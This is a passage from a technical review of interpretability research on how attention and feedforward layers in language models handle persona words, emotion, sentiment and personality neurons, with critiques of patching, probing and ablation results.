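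The last experiment tested how feedforward layers affect attention. Poonia and Jain took runs with a racial or colour word and replaced a feedforward layer's output with its value from a run with a positive or negative word. The heads that had attended strongly to the persona token then attended to it much less. Patching only the persona token also had this effect, and for most heads only layer 1 mattered. The published illustration uses a single algebra question, with activations from the "good" run patched into the "Asian" run.

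This is the study's best evidence that early feedforward layers and middle attention layers interact, because the researchers changed a feedforward output and saw the attention heads' behaviour change. High scores for both sets of layers could have arisen without any interaction. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a patched component carries the effects of every clean layer before it, so the clean output of attention layer 10 would restore the answer whether its information came from feedforward layer 1 or directly from the embedding.

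### How much did the persona matter?

The persona words changed the model's performance very little. On average, Llama 3.2 1B gave the correct answer a probability 0.0027 lower (about a quarter of a percentage point) with negative words than with positive ones. The difference was statistically significant (t = 11.7). The first version of the study, from July 2025, reported a gap of 0.0045 for the same model. Racial and colour words showed no consistent pattern.

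The ranking of the words also differed between models. In Llama 3.2 1B, "good" came first and "bad" last. In Llama 3.2 3B, "stupid" ranked just above "good", and in Qwen "Brown" came second and "good" tenth. If early layers gave these words a stable persona meaning that affected exam performance, the rankings would probably agree more, at least between the two Llama models.

For each pair of personas, Poonia and Jain list how many questions Llama 3.2 1B answered correctly with only one of the two. These counts of changed answers are more useful for understanding the patching experiment.

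| Pair | Only first persona correct | Only second persona correct | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good, sharp | 71 | 72 | 143 | −1 |
| Asian, Indian | 164 | 149 | 313 | 15 |
| White, Black | 188 | 157 | 345 | 31 |
| Asian, Yellow | 185 | 198 | 383 | −13 |
| African, British | 197 | 195 | 392 | 2 |
| Indian, Brown | 203 | 203 | 406 | 0 |
| helpful assistant, Asian | 262 | 227 | 489 | 35 |
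| dumb, bad | 237 | 255 | 492 | −18 |
| good, bad | 272 | 245 | 517 | 27 |
| helpful assistant, White | 300 | 246 | 546 | 54 |

Replacing "good" with "bad" turned 272 right answers into wrong ones and 245 wrong answers into right ones. The good student got 7,106 answers right (50.6%) and the bad student got 7,079 (50.4%). If each of the 517 changes were a coin toss, a difference of 27 or more would occur about a quarter of the time. A difference at least as large as 54, the largest in the table, would occur about 2% of the time, but with ten independent pairs, the chance of seeing at least one that extreme would be roughly one in five.

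The small drop in probability is compatible with answers changing almost equally in both directions. A bad persona may make the model slightly worse on average, even if most individual changes have nothing to do with ability. Plausibly, the model gave its top answers nearly equal probability on these questions, so any change to the prompt could have changed its choice, though the study doesn't test this. Rewording the prompt without changing the persona, for example from "You are" to "You're", would show how many answers change anyway.

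The patching experiment used the 272 questions where the good student was right and the bad one wrong, and left out the 245 where the reverse was true. On these questions, any patch that makes the bad student's run more like the good student's tends to make the correct answer more likely. High scores therefore show which layers carry the difference between the words "good" and "bad", but not that those layers carry anything about being a capable student.

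Patching activations from the "good" run into the "bad" run on the 245 omitted questions could separate the two explanations. The good student got these questions wrong, so a layer that just passes on the difference between the words should lower the correct answer's score on them, while a layer that carries competence should raise it on both the omitted and the included questions.

The same selection of questions weakens the study's claim about bias. Patching from the helpful assistant into the Asian or White student had especially large effects, and Poonia and Jain concluded that the patched components introduce a bias that hampers reasoning. But they tested only questions where the assistant was right and the student wrong. On 227 other questions, the Asian student was right and the assistant wrong, and patching on those would probably have made the model's answers worse. These prompts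 also differ in more than the persona word, since "assistant" becomes "student", and this larger change could explain the larger effect.

Poonia and Jain also point to the low patching scores for "good" and "sharp" as a sign that meaning matters. Swapping those two words changed 143 answers, compared with 517 for "good" and "bad", which supports their reading. But "dumb" and "bad" are also close in meaning, and swapping them changed 492. Similarity of meaning, as people would judge it, therefore doesn't predict the number of changed answers very well.

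### How far the early peak follows from token position

Token position explains part of the result. The first feedforward layer's input was bound to differ at the persona token, and any effect of the layer's output there had to be indirect. Neither fact supports a special role for feedforward layers in representing personas.

Stolfo and colleagues came close to running the missing comparison with words that don't assign a persona. Besides changing the numbers in arithmetic questions, they changed the operation, such as asking for a product instead of a sum. Early feedforward layers had a large effect at the word for the operation, as they did at the numbers. Their models and measure differed from those in the persona experiment, so the effect sizes can't be compared, but their results show that the early peak doesn't require a persona.

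The causal mask also limits what the first feedforward layer can represent. At the position of "good", the model can't access the later word "student", so the layer can represent "good" in the context of "You are a" but can't distinguish a good student from a good cook. At "sharp", it can't even distinguish a sharp student from a sharp knife. The layer may add useful associations to the adjective, but the model can represent the whole persona only at "student" or later, once attention has combined the adjective with the noun.

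The result for attention layer 1 could have gone either way, because that layer runs first in these models and has the same access to the persona word as the feedforward layer. It did not stand out in the two Llama models, which is evidence that the feedforward layer does more of the early persona processing there. It did stand out in Qwen, where early attention also plays a larger role in factual recall. The Qwen result may therefore reflect a difference between model families, and "feedforward before attention" may describe only Llama.

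The effect faded quickly after layer 1. The middle attention layers read the persona token only around layers 9 to 11, so feedforward layers 2 to 8 could still have changed what they read at that token, but individually these layers had little effect. In the factual-recall work on early enrichment, by contrast, associations with a subject built up over many layers. A large effect at one layer, with little afterwards, looks more like a single re-encoding of the word than a gradual build-up of a persona. However, single-layer patches can miss small contributions spread across several layers, so confirming this would require patching layers 2 to 8 together.

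### What the result adds

The experiment does tell something about what later layers read. When Poonia and Jain patched feedforward layer 1 at the persona token, they left the embedding of the corrupted word in place. With "good" as the clean word and "bad" as the corrupted one, the vector leaving the first block was

$$h_1 = e_{\text{bad}} + a_{\text{bad}} + m_{\text{good}}$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a$ the output of attention layer 1 and $m$ the output of feedforward layer 1. The embedding of "bad" was still available to every later layer, yet the answer moved towards that of the good student. In the attention experiment, likewise, heads attended less to the persona token although the embedding of "Asian" was still there. Later layers must therefore rely, at least in part, on what the feedforward layer wrote.

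There is a precedent in GPT-2 Small, in a task about names. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go to the store and one of them gives the other a drink, the model must predict who receives it. *Copy Suppression* found that a head in one of the last layers distinguishes between the two names using a signal that comes mostly from the first feedforward layer. When the head's input at important words was limited to the first feedforward layer's version of those words, its attention typically fell by 0.09, from an average of 0.21. So a late head can depend on the first feedforward layer to identify a word, even when no persona is involved, and still use other information as well.

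How strongly Llama 3.2 1B relies on the feedforward output remains uncertain. Poonia and Jain found that patching layer 1 at one position did nearly as much as patching it at all positions, but both are feedforward patches, so comparing them doesn't measure that reliance. $\Delta_r$ is not a share of the total difference between the clean and corrupted runs, so the scores don't show whether layer 1 restored most of that difference or only a little. When only one token differs, replacing its embedding before the first layer would reproduce the clean run exactly. That patch's score would be the maximum to compare layer 1's score against.

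A denoising patch also can't show that the embedding is unimportant, because the embedding and the feedforward output could each be enough to shift the answer. The fall in attention is evidence against complete redundancy, but settling the question would require the reverse test, with a clean embedding and a corrupted feedforward output.

The feedforward layer's influence may also come from the size of its output. If the output is much larger than the embedding, it will dominate the sum in the equation above, whatever it contains. Poonia and Jain don't report the sizes of the two vectors. Influence due to size would still matter to anyone who wants to change the model, but it would be weaker evidence that the layer adds meaning.

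### Longer personas

Poonia and Jain deliberately chose persona words that are one token long. Many words have more than one token, and *Inside the LLM Word Factory* gives a reason to expect feedforward layers and attention to act in a different order on those words. The study split ordinary words into two tokens, such as "poor" into "po" and "or", and measured how well Llama 2 7B reconstructed the whole word at the second token. It compared splits the model handled well with splits it handled badly, and patched activations from the first group into the second.

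When two splits differed only in their first token, patching the attention output in the second block closed 53% of the gap between them. When they differed only in their second token, the same patch closed 1%, while patching the feedforward output in that block closed 53%. Attention brought in the first token, and the feedforward layer combined it with the second. The same pattern appeared in all twelve models tested, so attention would probably have to act before a feedforward layer could represent a persona word of several tokens. The study used only words that also exist as single tokens, so it doesn't show whether rare words work the same way.

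Personas in practice are often several sentences long and affect whole replies instead of a single letter. In *As X, Do Y*, Xu (2026) studied such personas in small Gemma and Qwen models, using descriptions of an engineer, a doctor, a chef and others. In one experiment, Xu checked whether 80-token replies contained words typical of the persona, such as "single point of failure" for the engineer.

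| Condition | Replies with at least one typical expression |
|---|---|
| Full persona prompt | 16 of 24 |
| Persona's contribution subtracted at the last position, in layer 14 | 15 of 24 |
| No persona text | 1 of 24 |

Subtracting the persona's contribution at the last position had little effect when the persona text stayed in the prompt. Xu also removed the persona text and inserted the last-position activation from the full persona run. This reduced the median difference between the two runs' predictions over ten tokens only from 3.05 to 2.64, where zero means identical predictions. Xu concludes that the model keeps attending back to the persona text while writing a longer reply.

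That fits one part of Poonia and Jain's account, in which attention collects information about the persona from the persona's own tokens. But Xu patched the whole residual stream, so the experiment can't show whether feedforward or attention layers put the information there. The simple order found for "good" and "bad" may not hold for a description several sentences long, because attention can combine words many times before the reply begins.

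## Which layers act first when a model reads or expresses emotion and sentiment?

In the persona experiment, the first feedforward layer acted on the persona word, and attention layers in the middle of the network read the result. Experiments on emotion seem to show the reverse order, with attention acting first and feedforward layers slightly later. However, the main evidence for that order comes from the last position of the prompt, where the model gives its answer, while the early feedforward effect in the persona experiment came from the persona word near the start.

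Emotion research also covers two tasks. A model reads an emotion when it labels someone else's text as sad, and it expresses one when it writes a sad reply.

### Reading an emotion at the last position

Tak and colleagues tested ten models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on short accounts of real events, written by crowd workers about a time they felt one of 13 emotions. "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" came from someone who felt pride, and "A housemate came at me with a knife" from someone who felt fear. Each prompt contained two solved examples and ended with "Answer:", so the model's next token was its label for the emotion. Even people agree with the writer only about half the time, so the researchers kept only the accounts that a model labelled correctly, which left at least 2,700 per model.

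In Llama 3.2 1B, linear probes trained to read emotion from the residual stream at the last position grew more accurate until layer 10 of 16, then levelled off. A probe with a hidden layer did considerably better in the early layers, although it also peaked around layer 10. Some information about the emotion therefore reaches the last position before layer 10, in a form that linear probes decode poorly.

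They then patched activations from the model's run on an account of one emotion into its run on an account of another, five consecutive layers at a time, and counted how often the model switched to the first account's label. In Llama 3.2 1B, patching attention outputs worked at layers 9 to 11, and patching feedforward outputs worked slightly later. The order was the same in the other models, also in their middle layers. A five-layer window can't measure such a small lag precisely, because windows centred on neighbouring layers share four of their five layers.

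Ablation results also supported the role of attention. Zeroing the attention output at layer 10 reduced accuracy much more than zeroing the feedforward output there. After layer 10, removing an attention layer's output made little difference, even when it was removed at every position. Layer 9 was also the first layer in which the last position attended mainly to emotional words. In a control task where the model had to name the first word of each text, the final attention layers mattered most, so layers 9 to 11 are not simply where this model answers any question.

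Steering results also fit this account. Adding a direction for pleasantness at layer 9 made the model answer "joy" and "pride" more often. The same change had little effect in the last layers, and adding the direction strongly in early layers sometimes made those answers less common.

Attention came first because of the token position. Every prompt ends with the same tokens, so the emotion had to reach that position through attention, and the experiment could only measure how deep in the network this happens. The architecture also fixed the order at the persona word.

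The two results are therefore compatible and may describe two stages of the same process. Both experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, and both identified attention layers 9 to 11. Feedforward layers might first process the emotional words at those words' own positions. The middle attention layers would then collect the result at the last position, where feedforward layers would help turn it into an answer. Tak and colleagues tested only the end of this process. They repeated their experiments on the last five tokens and found a clear effect only at the final one, but those five tokens cover just the end of the account and would often not include the words that carry the emotion.

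Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) later had trouble reproducing the patching result in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, although they also used prompts with an instruction and solved examples, and their texts included the accounts from Tak and colleagues' experiment. Patching attention or feedforward outputs rarely transferred the emotion, even across five layers, and only patching the whole residual stream worked well. So the evidence that the answer is mostly settled by the middle layers is stronger than the evidence about whether attention or feedforward layers settle it.

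### Sentiment at the words and at the commas

Early work on sentiment studied attention, and most later work has too. In *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis*, Wu, Nguyen and Ong (2020) traced attention weights back through small transformers they had trained to rate film reviews and life stories. They found that the weights accumulated on emotional words, but they deliberately left feedforward layers out of the calculation, so the result can't show which kind of layer acted first.

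In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a single direction in the residual stream that separates positive text from negative text. One method subtracted the average vector of negative adjectives, such as "horrible", from that of positive ones, such as "incredible". Five methods gave similar directions in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical.

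They then traced how GPT-2 Small completes a short film review that ends with "Conclusion: This movie is". Nine attention heads were mainly responsible for the completion. Some attended directly from the last position to the adjective and verb. Others copied the sentiment to the second "movie", a neutral word, where later heads read it.

Larger models also stored information about sentiment at punctuation marks. In one test, Pythia 2.8B was given a text about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them, and predicted how one of them felt about an invitation. Changing the activations only at the phrases about loving and hating parties reduced the gap between the right and wrong answers' logits by 38%, and changing them only at the commas after those phrases reduced it by 37%. When the researchers added 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, changing the activations at the full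 stops had a larger effect than changing them at the phrases.

The same happened with real film reviews. On reviews that Pythia 2.8B had classified correctly, removing the sentiment direction at every token cut accuracy from 100% to 62%, and removing it only at the commas cut accuracy to 82%. Attention can therefore move sentiment more than once before the model answers, and feedforward layers at the comma can process it between moves. An experiment that patches only the emotional word and the last position would miss this middle stage.

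The role of feedforward layers at the emotional words is less clear. In the film-review task, Tigges and colleagues found that the model's answer didn't depend on the output of other components at the adjective and verb. This suggests that the heads could read sentiment from the words' embeddings without needing an early feedforward step like the one in the persona account. But they say they studied attention heads almost exclusively, so they may have missed such a step.

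Negation provides an example of attention acting before a feedforward neuron. "Hesitate" is usually negative, but "I would not hesitate" is positive. Tigges and colleagues found a feedforward neuron in layer 3 of GPT-2 Small that responds to "hesitate" after a negation and writes along the sentiment direction. Part of its input comes from an attention head in layer 1 that attends from "hesitate" to "not". Both the head and the neuron act at the emotional word itself. They traced only this neuron in detail, but the sentiment change it contributes to is common. In 27 examples of negated words, the word's sentiment, measured along one version of the sentiment direction, flipped between layers 1 and 10 in 96% of cases.

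### Why probes point to different layers

In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) trained probes on three Llama models. Unlike Tak and colleagues, they concluded that positive and negative sentiment is clearest in the middle layers and specific emotions in the early ones. Their emotion data were short texts with six labels, including joy, anger and love.

They also compared ways of turning a text's many token vectors into one input for the probe. One used only the last token's vector, and others pooled the vectors of all the tokens, for example by taking the average or maximum of each dimension across tokens. The best pooled probes concatenated the average, maximum and minimum.

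| Model | Best pooled probe for emotion | Best last-token probe for emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.8%, layer 1 | 68.3%, layer 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2%, layer 1 | 69.4%, layer 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.9%, layer 0 | 68.9%, layer 4 |

Pooling combines information across words, as attention does, so a pooled probe can use the whole text even at a layer where the model itself has barely combined the words. If "furious" and "unfair" both appear in a message, the probe can use both at layer 0. The high scores therefore show that early layers contain the emotional meaning of individual words, but those layers do not necessarily represent the emotion of the text as a whole. The early peak is also inconsistent, since another pooled probe on the 1B model reached the same 78.8% at layer 10.

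The claim that sentiment belongs in the middle layers also depends on probing only the last token. In the 8B model, the best last-token probe for one set of film reviews used layer 14. With pooling across tokens, layer 3 scored 96.05% and layer 14 scored 95.99%, a difference of about one review out of 1,821.

Tak and colleagues found emotion in the middle layers, while Di Palma and colleagues found it in the early ones. Maheswaran and Desarkar suspected that the prompts and datasets explained the difference, so they probed the last position using different instructions and several datasets, including the tweets that Di Palma and colleagues had used.

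| Prompt for the tweets, Llama 3.1 8B | Highest accuracy | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 57% | layers 3 to 7 |
| Instruction to identify the emotion | 81% | layers 25 to 27 |
| Instruction with solved examples | 78% | layers 24 to 26 |
| Longer version of the instruction alone | 58% | layers 5 to 9 |

Adding a short instruction moved the peak from an early layer to a late one, even though the model, tweets and position were the same. This makes sense if the model brings information about emotion to the last position mainly when that information helps predict the next token. After a tweet with no question, the next token could be almost anything.

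The last row complicates this explanation. The longer instruction had the same purpose as the short one, but its result resembled the one with no instruction. Something about its wording must matter, but Maheswaran and Desarkar don't identify what. Until someone does, a peak layer from a single prompt is weak evidence about where a model reads emotion.

### Emotion neurons

Other researchers have looked for single feedforward neurons that respond to particular emotions. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B and 70B artificial dialogues labelled with six emotions. For each neuron, they measured how often it was active on the tokens of each emotion. They scaled the six rates so that they added up to one and calculated the entropy:

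$$H = -\sum_{e} p_e \log p_e$$

Here $p_e$ is the scaled rate for emotion $e$. A neuron that is active only for disgust has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to all six emotions has the maximum, about 1.79. The researchers selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. This rule would select neurons even in a model with none specialised for emotion, so the selection alone doesn't show that emotion neurons exist.

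In the 8B model, the selected neurons were rare in the early layers and most common in the middle. In the 70B model, they were common in the earliest layers and became rarer towards the last layers. The layers that came first therefore differed even between two models from the same family.

To test whether the neurons mattered, Lee and colleagues masked (ablated) them and measured how well the model recognised the matching emotion.

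| Model | Masked neurons | Recognition of that emotion |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | Disgust | fell from 96.11% to 37.22% |
| 8B | Happiness | almost unchanged |
| 8B | Anger | rose slightly |
| 70B | Surprise | fell from 93.17% to 73.83% |
| 70B | Disgust | almost unchanged |

Lee and colleagues suggest that masking sometimes has no effect because other neurons compensate. That is plausible, since McGrath and colleagues found that later layers compensated for ablated ones. But the masked neurons may respond to the wording of the dialogues rather than to emotion. Maheswaran and Desarkar looked for emotion neurons in several datasets and found roughly 100 to 200 per layer in each, but only about 10 per layer appeared across datasets.

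A later paper, *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also reports that ordinary masking has counterintuitive effects, and it proposes an adaptive version. The evidence from speech is more positive. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman intervened on neurons in three audio models and found that some affect emotion recognition. But studies of neurons alone can't show whether attention had to deliver information to those neurons first.

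### Expressing an emotion

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, studied how a model writes with emotion. They created 480 short descriptions, without emotion words, of everyday events such as a team meeting that goes well or badly. Llama 3.2 3B replied to each description six times, each time with an instruction, such as "Always reply in anger", that named a different emotion (anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust). This resembles the persona experiment, since one word near the start of the prompt changes how the model should respond.

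The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last position and plotted it in two dimensions. The points for the six emotions overlapped in the first block (layer 0) and formed separate groups only from layer 9. Yet after some processing, a linear probe could identify the emotion perfectly at layer 0 (F1 score of 1.0).

The difference arises because, for each event, Wang and colleagues averaged the six activations and subtracted this average from each one. This removes whatever the six runs have in common, including the event, and leaves only the effect of the emotion word. The invented numbers below show this for one dimension and two emotions.

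| Event | Anger | Fear | Average | Anger minus average | Fear minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team meeting | 5.01 | 4.99 | 5.00 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Train journey | 2.01 | 1.99 | 2.00 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Clinic visit | 8.01 | 7.99 | 8.00 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

No cut-off separates anger from fear in the original numbers, because the events differ far more than the emotions do. After the subtraction, the sign alone separates them. A perfect score shows that the emotion word has a consistent, though possibly tiny, effect at layer 0. The subtraction also uses runs with other emotions, which the model doesn't have when it writes a single reply. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so a probe might also succeed without the subtraction. A two-dimensional plot would still not show the difference until it became large, which seems to happen around layer 9.

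The score doesn't support early feedforward encoding either. The last token is the same under all six instructions, so attention must have brought in the difference first. It may have brought in little more than the identity of the word "anger" or "fear". Training the probe on "anger" and testing it on "fury" would show whether layer 0 already represents the emotion.

### From components to circuits

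Wang and colleagues next looked for the neurons and heads that produce each emotion. They averaged the processed activations to get a direction $d_e$ for every emotion and layer. A neuron's contribution to it is

$$c_j = g_j\,(w_j \cdot d_e)$$

where $g_j$ is the neuron's activation and $w_j$ its output vector. A neuron ranks highly if it is strongly active and its output points towards the emotion. For attention, the researchers set one head at a time to zero and measured how far the residual stream moved back along the emotion direction.

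Removing the two to four highest-ranked neurons in each layer sharply reduced the model's emotion score, and removing up to 128 reduced it only a little further. However, the score measures how far the residual stream points along the same directions that the researchers used to choose the neurons, so removing the neurons that contribute most to those directions would almost inevitably lower it. The test doesn't show that the replies became less emotional.

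The researchers also needed to compare layers. They added a small push along the emotion direction after one attention or feedforward layer and measured its effect at the end of the network:

$$I = \frac{(h'_{\text{final}} - h_{\text{final}})\cdot d_{\text{ref}}}{\alpha\,\sigma}$$

The numerator is the change in the final residual stream along a reference direction averaged over layers 21 to 25. The denominator is the size of the push, with $\sigma$ scaling it to match the usual size of that layer's output. The score $I$ measures how well the effect of a push at a given depth persists to the final residual stream. It doesn't measure how much emotion the layer itself adds, so it can't show whether attention or feedforward layers create the emotion.

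Finally, the researchers combined the neurons and attention heads into a circuit for each emotion. Each circuit could include 560 of them, an average of ten for each of the model's 28 attention and 28 feedforward layers. Every layer received a minimum number, and layers with higher influence scores received more. To produce an emotion without asking the model for it, the researchers increased the activity of the circuit's neurons and heads by the amount that an instruction to express that emotion normally adds.

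GPT-4o-mini judged that 99.65% of the circuit method's replies matched the intended emotion. This was well above the 91.22% for steering with a vector in layers 11 to 20, but less than one percentage point above the 98.96% for directly instructing the model to use the emotion.

Both methods did worse on Qwen 2.5 7B, especially for negative emotions.

| Emotion | Llama, steering | Llama, circuit | Qwen, instruction | Qwen, steering | Qwen, circuit |
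|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 93.3% | 98.1% | 95.8% | 0.6% | 18.3% |
| Sadness | 96.0% | 100% | 87.3% | 4.9% | 56.7% |
| Fear | 96.9% | 100% | 93.5% | 0% | 40.6% |
| Disgust | 93.8% | 100% | 88.3% | 3.7% | 100% |
| Happiness | 99.6% | 99.8% | 90.8% | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Surprise | 67.7% | 100% | 94.2% | 92.6% | 94.8% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes Qwen harder to steer towards negative emotions. But a general block on negative emotion would not explain why Qwen expressed these emotions readily when instructed to, or why the circuit method raised disgust from 3.7% to 100%. The steering vector may have been applied in the wrong layers or at the wrong strength for this model.

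### Are the neurons specialised and the heads shared?

In Llama, the circuits for different emotions overlapped less in their neurons (0.056 on average) than in their attention heads (0.454). Wang and colleagues conclude that feedforward neurons are specific to an emotion, while attention heads form pathways that different emotions share.

The number of available components explains much of this gap. Llama 3.2 3B has 8,192 neurons in each feedforward layer but only 24 heads in each attention layer. If two circuits each contained ten heads picked at random from the same 24, they would share about four. That is an overlap of 0.26 or 0.42, depending on the measure, which is not far below the reported value. Two random sets of ten neurons from the same 8,192 would have an overlap of about 0.001 or less. The observed neuron overlap is therefore low in absolute terms but dozens of times higher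 than chance. This comparison is rough because the real circuits contain different numbers of components in different layers, but it weakens the contrast between heads and neurons.

The head results in Qwen also need caution. Removing the highest-ranked head in each layer lowered the emotion score by an average of 107 points across the six emotions, while removing a random head lowered it by 129. However, removing eight selected heads per layer did more damage than removing eight random ones, and strengthening selected heads had much more effect than strengthening random ones, so the ranking does contain some information.

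The circuit experiment changed neurons and heads together in every layer. Its success shows that the combination can produce emotional replies, but not which part acted first or whether one would have been enough. Changing the neurons alone and the heads alone, and judging the replies each time, would separate their effects.

### Emotion in images

*Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on the order in which layers act in models that process images. The researchers paired images that express an emotion with edited, neutral versions. They gave a 36-layer Qwen model one image from a pair, along with a text about a neutral event. They then patched activations from the run with the emotional image into the run with the neutral one and measured how often the model's reply expressed the emotion.

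| Layers | Position where patching helped most | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | Image | 15.0% |
| 8 to 18 | Text of the question | 16.2% |
| 19 to 35 | Last token | 17.3% |

Information about the emotion passes from the image tokens to the text tokens and then to the last token, much as sentiment information in Pythia passes through a comma token before it reaches the answer. Here too, the layer that seems to matter depends on which position the researchers patch.

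Which heads mattered also changed with depth. The heads that shaped the emotion by layer 19 mostly differed between emotions, although sadness, anger and fear shared some. The heads that mattered for the final layer were the same for all four emotions in the study. A single overlap figure for the whole network, like the one Wang and colleagues report, would not show such a change.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for feedforward neurons in lower layers that influence these heads. They traced back from a head's key, the part of its calculation that determines which tokens it attends to. Neurons in the middle layers promoted words for causes of an emotion, such as "killing", and those in deeper layers promoted names of emotions, such as "angry". Making the selected neurons 1.5 times as active raised the share of correctly recognised emotions on one benchmark from 53.9% to 59.1%. Doing the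 same to random neurons raised it to 55.0%.

This result is the closest to the persona result, in which changing an early feedforward output changed what later heads attended to. But Zhang and colleagues searched for neurons only in layers below each head, so they could only have found feedforward layers acting before attention. They would also need to trace what activates those neurons, since earlier attention heads may have supplied the information.

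## In which layers do personality and style neurons sit, and what does changing them do?

Most searches for personality and style neurons find them in the middle or late layers, whereas Poonia and Jain found that the first feedforward layer had the largest effect at the persona word. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because in the searches researchers recorded neurons while the model wrote in character or read a statement or a styled text, and none of them measured activity at a persona word.

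Five of the studies used the same model, Llama 3 8B, so any differences in the layers they identify are more likely to come from their methods than from the model. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 feedforward neurons each, or about 459,000 in total.

### Finding personality neurons

Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons linked to the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They used ChatGPT to write roughly 36,000 questions per trait, each paired with a personality description. The questions describe everyday dilemmas, such as whether to lend a friend money saved for a holiday.

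The model answered in opposite characters, for example as an extravert and as an introvert. For each neuron $i$, the researchers calculated the share of generated tokens on which it was active, meaning that its activation $a_i$ was above zero:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[a_i(t) > 0\right] \qquad\qquad \delta_i = P_i^{+} - P_i^{-}$$

Here $n$ is the number of generated tokens, and $\delta_i$ is the difference in how often neuron $i$ is active between the two characters. A neuron that is active on 60% of tokens in extraverted answers and 35% in introverted ones has a $\delta$ of 0.25. Neurons with a $\delta$ above 0.10 counted as extraversion neurons, and those below −0.10 as introversion neurons. This selected about 20,000 neurons (roughly 4% of the model's total), apparently for each trait.

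The 10% threshold can exclude neurons that respond to rare tokens. Suppose a neuron in an early layer responds only to exclamation marks, which make up 4% of the tokens in extraverted answers and none in introverted ones. Its $\delta$ can't exceed 0.04, so it falls below the threshold even though it separates the two characters perfectly. A neuron in a later layer can respond to the tone of the whole passage and stay active on most of its tokens. In Geva and colleagues' 2020 study, early neurons responded mostly to shallow patterns such as a shared last word, so the threshold may undercount personality neurons in early layers.

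### The editing rule

To make the model more extraverted, Deng and colleagues changed the activations of the selected neurons at every layer while it wrote:

$$a_i' = \begin{cases} a_i + \gamma\, a_{95}\, f(\delta_i) & \text{if } \delta_i > 0.10 \\ \min(0, a_i) & \text{if } \delta_i < -0.10 \\ a_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad f(\delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(|\delta|-0.15)}}$$

The value $a_{95}$ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's usual activation. The overall strength is set by $\gamma$, which was 1.4 for this model. The function $f$ gives more weight to neurons that differ more between the two characters. The table applies the rule to neurons with an invented $a_{95}$ of 2.

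| $\delta$ | Weight $f(\delta)$ | Change to the activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.73 | +1.4 × 2 × 0.73 = +2.05 |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | +1.4 × 2 × 0.50 = +1.40 |
| just above 0.10 | 0.38 | +1.4 × 2 × 0.38 = +1.06 |
| 0.05 | not used | none |
| −0.25 | not used | any positive value becomes 0 |

This is a strong intervention because it raises the activation of the neuron in the top row by slightly more than that neuron's 95th percentile on every token. Even where the neuron would have been inactive, it is now as active as it normally is on its top 5% of tokens.

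In Llama, the same increase in a neuron's activation can add the neuron's output vector at one token and subtract it at another. Llama multiplies the activation by a second number that it computes from the same input, and this number can be negative.

### How well the edit worked

The model answered about 90 new questions per trait, and ChatGPT rated each answer from 1 to 5 for that trait. *Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same test and explains how the ratings become a score out of 10. When the target is the opposite of the trait, the rating is subtracted from 6, and the results for the two targets are added. A model that gave the same answers for both targets would therefore score 6, not 0. The third column below shows how far each method moved the model from 6 towards 10.

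| Method | Trait score | Share of the way from 6 to 10 | Fluency out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 9.61 | 90% | 9.84 |
| Editing neurons | 9.43 | 86% | 9.86 |
| Prompt with a detailed description | 9.43 | 86% | 9.92 |
| Prompt with one adjective | 8.39 | 60% | 9.94 |
| Steering vector in one layer | 8.20 | 55% | 8.87 |
| Adjusting attention heads | 6.93 | 23% | 9.94 |

Editing neurons did almost as well as fine-tuning and matched a good prompt. Five human judges also ranked it about level with both. Fluency fell only slightly, partly because Deng and colleagues raised $\gamma$ only as far as fluency stayed close to that of prompting. Higher values generally strengthened the trait further but made the text less fluent.

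The edits also affected other abilities. Making the model more neurotic lowered its accuracy on a common-sense test from 76.5% to 69.5%, and its answers became anxious and unsure. Making it more conscientious slightly raised its scores on all the tests. The method worked less well in Mistral 7B, where a one-adjective prompt beat it on agreeableness (8.46 to 7.43) and conscientiousness.

The low score for attention heads may reflect how the heads were chosen and edited rather than how much attention matters for personality. The attention method chose heads using probes trained on a 300-item questionnaire, while the neuron method used tens of thousands of open questions much like those in the test. The two methods also changed the model in different ways and by different amounts. A fair comparison would use the same answers to select heads and neurons, and match the size of the edits.

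Deng and colleagues found most of the personality neurons in the deeper layers. But when they edited the neurons in only one layer, or in five consecutive layers, editing the middle layers changed agreeableness and neuroticism the most. Editing all the layers worked better than editing any group of them.

Deng and colleagues also strengthened a model's extraversion and neuroticism neurons at the same time. When they asked it whether to approach an influential person at a party, its answer expressed both excitement about the chance and worry about saying something stupid. They say that a prompt asking for both traits produced mainly extraversion. However, the prompted answer in their example mentions hyperventilating, so the contrast is less clear than they suggest.

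### Do the same neurons serve every topic?

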